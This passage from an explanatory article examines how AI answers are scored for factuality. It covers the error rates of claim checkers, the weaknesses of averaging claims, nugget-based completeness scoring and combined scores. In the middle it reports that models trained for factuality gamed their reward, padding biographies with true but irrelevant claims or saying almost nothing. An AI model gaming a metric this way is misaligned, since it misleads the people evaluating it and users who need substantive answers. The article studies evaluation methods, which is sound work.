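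*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for VeriScore, a checker that also extracts claims and searches the web for evidence. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, which shows how hard some are to judge. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If Arena's checkers had the same error rates, about a third of the claims they counted as false would be true. Arena's system may do better because it uses several checkers and calibrated probabilities.

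Consistent mistakes are more serious than random ones, which would mostly make differences between models harder to detect. VeriScore gives a true claim without supporting evidence the same label as a false one, which penalises answers that mention obscure facts. Calibrated probabilities reduce this penalty but don't remove it, because an answer still scores lower when the agents rate a true claim 0.5 instead of 0.95. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the measured accuracy of the longer answers fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed.

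Checkers also do worse on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. People labelled whether the evidence supported each claim and whether the claim directly answered the question. Six AI models, given the relevant web page, then judged the claims.

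| Checker | All claims | Claims that directly answer the question | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |

All six models were less accurate on the direct answers, though the difference was statistically significant for only three, including Sonnet 5. These questions are probably harder than most on Arena, and the models had to separate false claims from claims the evidence couldn't settle.

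The surrounding text could also sway a checker. When Niwa and colleagues showed one small Japanese model the whole answer as well as the claim, the share of claims it accepted rose from 54% to 93%. The shares for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less. Arena's agents verify claims one by one, which should help keep an answer's confident tone from influencing the verdict, provided the agents don't see the rest of the answer.

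Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. With that much money depending on its judgments, Arena would have good reason to publish its checkers' error rates and let outsiders test them.

### What an average leaves out

Arena's average gives every claim the same weight. Niwa and colleagues' data includes the question of whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, which it is. One answer could say there is normally a fee and then make four true statements about how to call an ambulance. Another could correctly say the call is free and make four more claims, one of which gets a minor detail wrong. Both would have four true claims out of five, so they would tie on factuality, although only the first gives the wrong answer to the question. This isn't a rare case, because only a quarter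 of the claims in the Japanese data answered the question directly.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) showed in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* that existing accuracy scores do a poor job of separating answers with errors in key information from better ones. They suggest weighting claims by importance, but admit that it isn't clear where the weights should come from. For example, a tourist and a hospital administrator might weight claims about ambulances very differently.

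An average also lets a model dilute its errors with true statements. If the formatted pasta answer added 17 true remarks about the history of pasta, its average would rise from 0.65 to 0.905. With T still at 0.05, the plain answer would receive only 0.71 of a win instead of 0.998, even though the formatted answer would still contain the mistake about boiling water.

Amatya and colleagues found this kind of padding when they reproduced five ways of training models to be more factual. One method rewards a model mainly for the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of that model's biographies. Another method produced a model that averaged only 0.6 claims per biography but had the highest accuracy, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. Arena voters should penalize both padding and saying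 too little, but they may penalize padding less because they tend to like longer answers.

Much of an answer's substance isn't factual in this sense. An argument can start from true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. A holiday plan can be accurate but ignore the user's budget. Even in mathematics, where models scored best, a checker looking for claims to verify on the web may confirm a theorem but skip the line where the calculation went wrong. Arena leaves relevance and helpfulness to the human votes, but voters can miss a flaw in reasoning as easily as a false fact, and polished writing can help hide both.

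### Scoring answers by the facts they should contain

Arena's measure also ignores what an answer leaves out. A year before the factuality setting, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tried the opposite approach on 5,103 single-exchange battles from Search Arena. It scored each answer by how many "nuggets" it contained, meaning individual facts a good answer should include.

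GPT-4.1 generated the nuggets from the question, both answers and relevant passages from the web pages in the dataset. It produced about 12.5 nuggets per battle and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". It then classified each answer as supporting each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The answer with the higher score won unless the gap was 0.07 or less, which the researchers treated as a tie. Their main results counted both kinds of nugget because a stricter score based only on vital ones worked poorly when there were few of them.

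Nugget scoring agreed with voters 54.7% of the time when they preferred the first answer and 52.5% of the time when they preferred the second. These figures count every nugget tie as a disagreement. When nugget scoring picked a winner in these battles, it agreed with the voter about 70% of the time (1,862 of 2,679). GPT-4.1 agreed slightly less often, about 68% of the time, when the researchers asked it to choose between the answers directly.

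Nugget scores disagreed with votes most often on ambiguous questions. For example, one user typed only "Potatoes", a request for which nobody could write a definitive list of facts. The answer covering history and nutrition scored higher on nuggets, but the one covering varieties and cooking won the vote.

The researchers hoped that nuggets would explain why people prefer one answer to another. Nuggets do show developers which facts an answer missed, but agreement between nugget scores and votes doesn't show that the missing facts caused the votes. GPT-4.1 drew its nuggets partly from the answers, and a longer answer usually supplies more of them, so the scores may agree with votes partly because both favour longer answers.

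A high nugget score also doesn't mean that an answer is accurate. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues generated nuggets from the two answers alone, with no web pages, agreement with voters hardly changed (54.8% and 52.4%). That version didn't check claims against any outside source, so a false claim could become a nugget. For example, the formatted pasta answer could earn credit for saying that water boils at a higher temperature.

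Nuggets measure completeness, and Arena's factuality setting measures accuracy. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes measuring both and giving more weight to important facts. Simpler scores already combine the two by setting a number of true claims, K, that a complete answer should contain. For example, an answer with 10 true claims out of 12 has an accuracy of 83%. If K is 20, its completeness is 50%, and the harmonic mean of the two, which is the usual combined score, is 0.63. If K is 10, its completeness is 100% and the combined score is 0.91.

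Researchers often set K to the median number of claims across the models they are comparing. If the other models write longer answers, K rises, and an unchanged answer looks less complete. Amatya and colleagues found that changing which models were compared could shift the combined score by more than 0.1 for identical answers.
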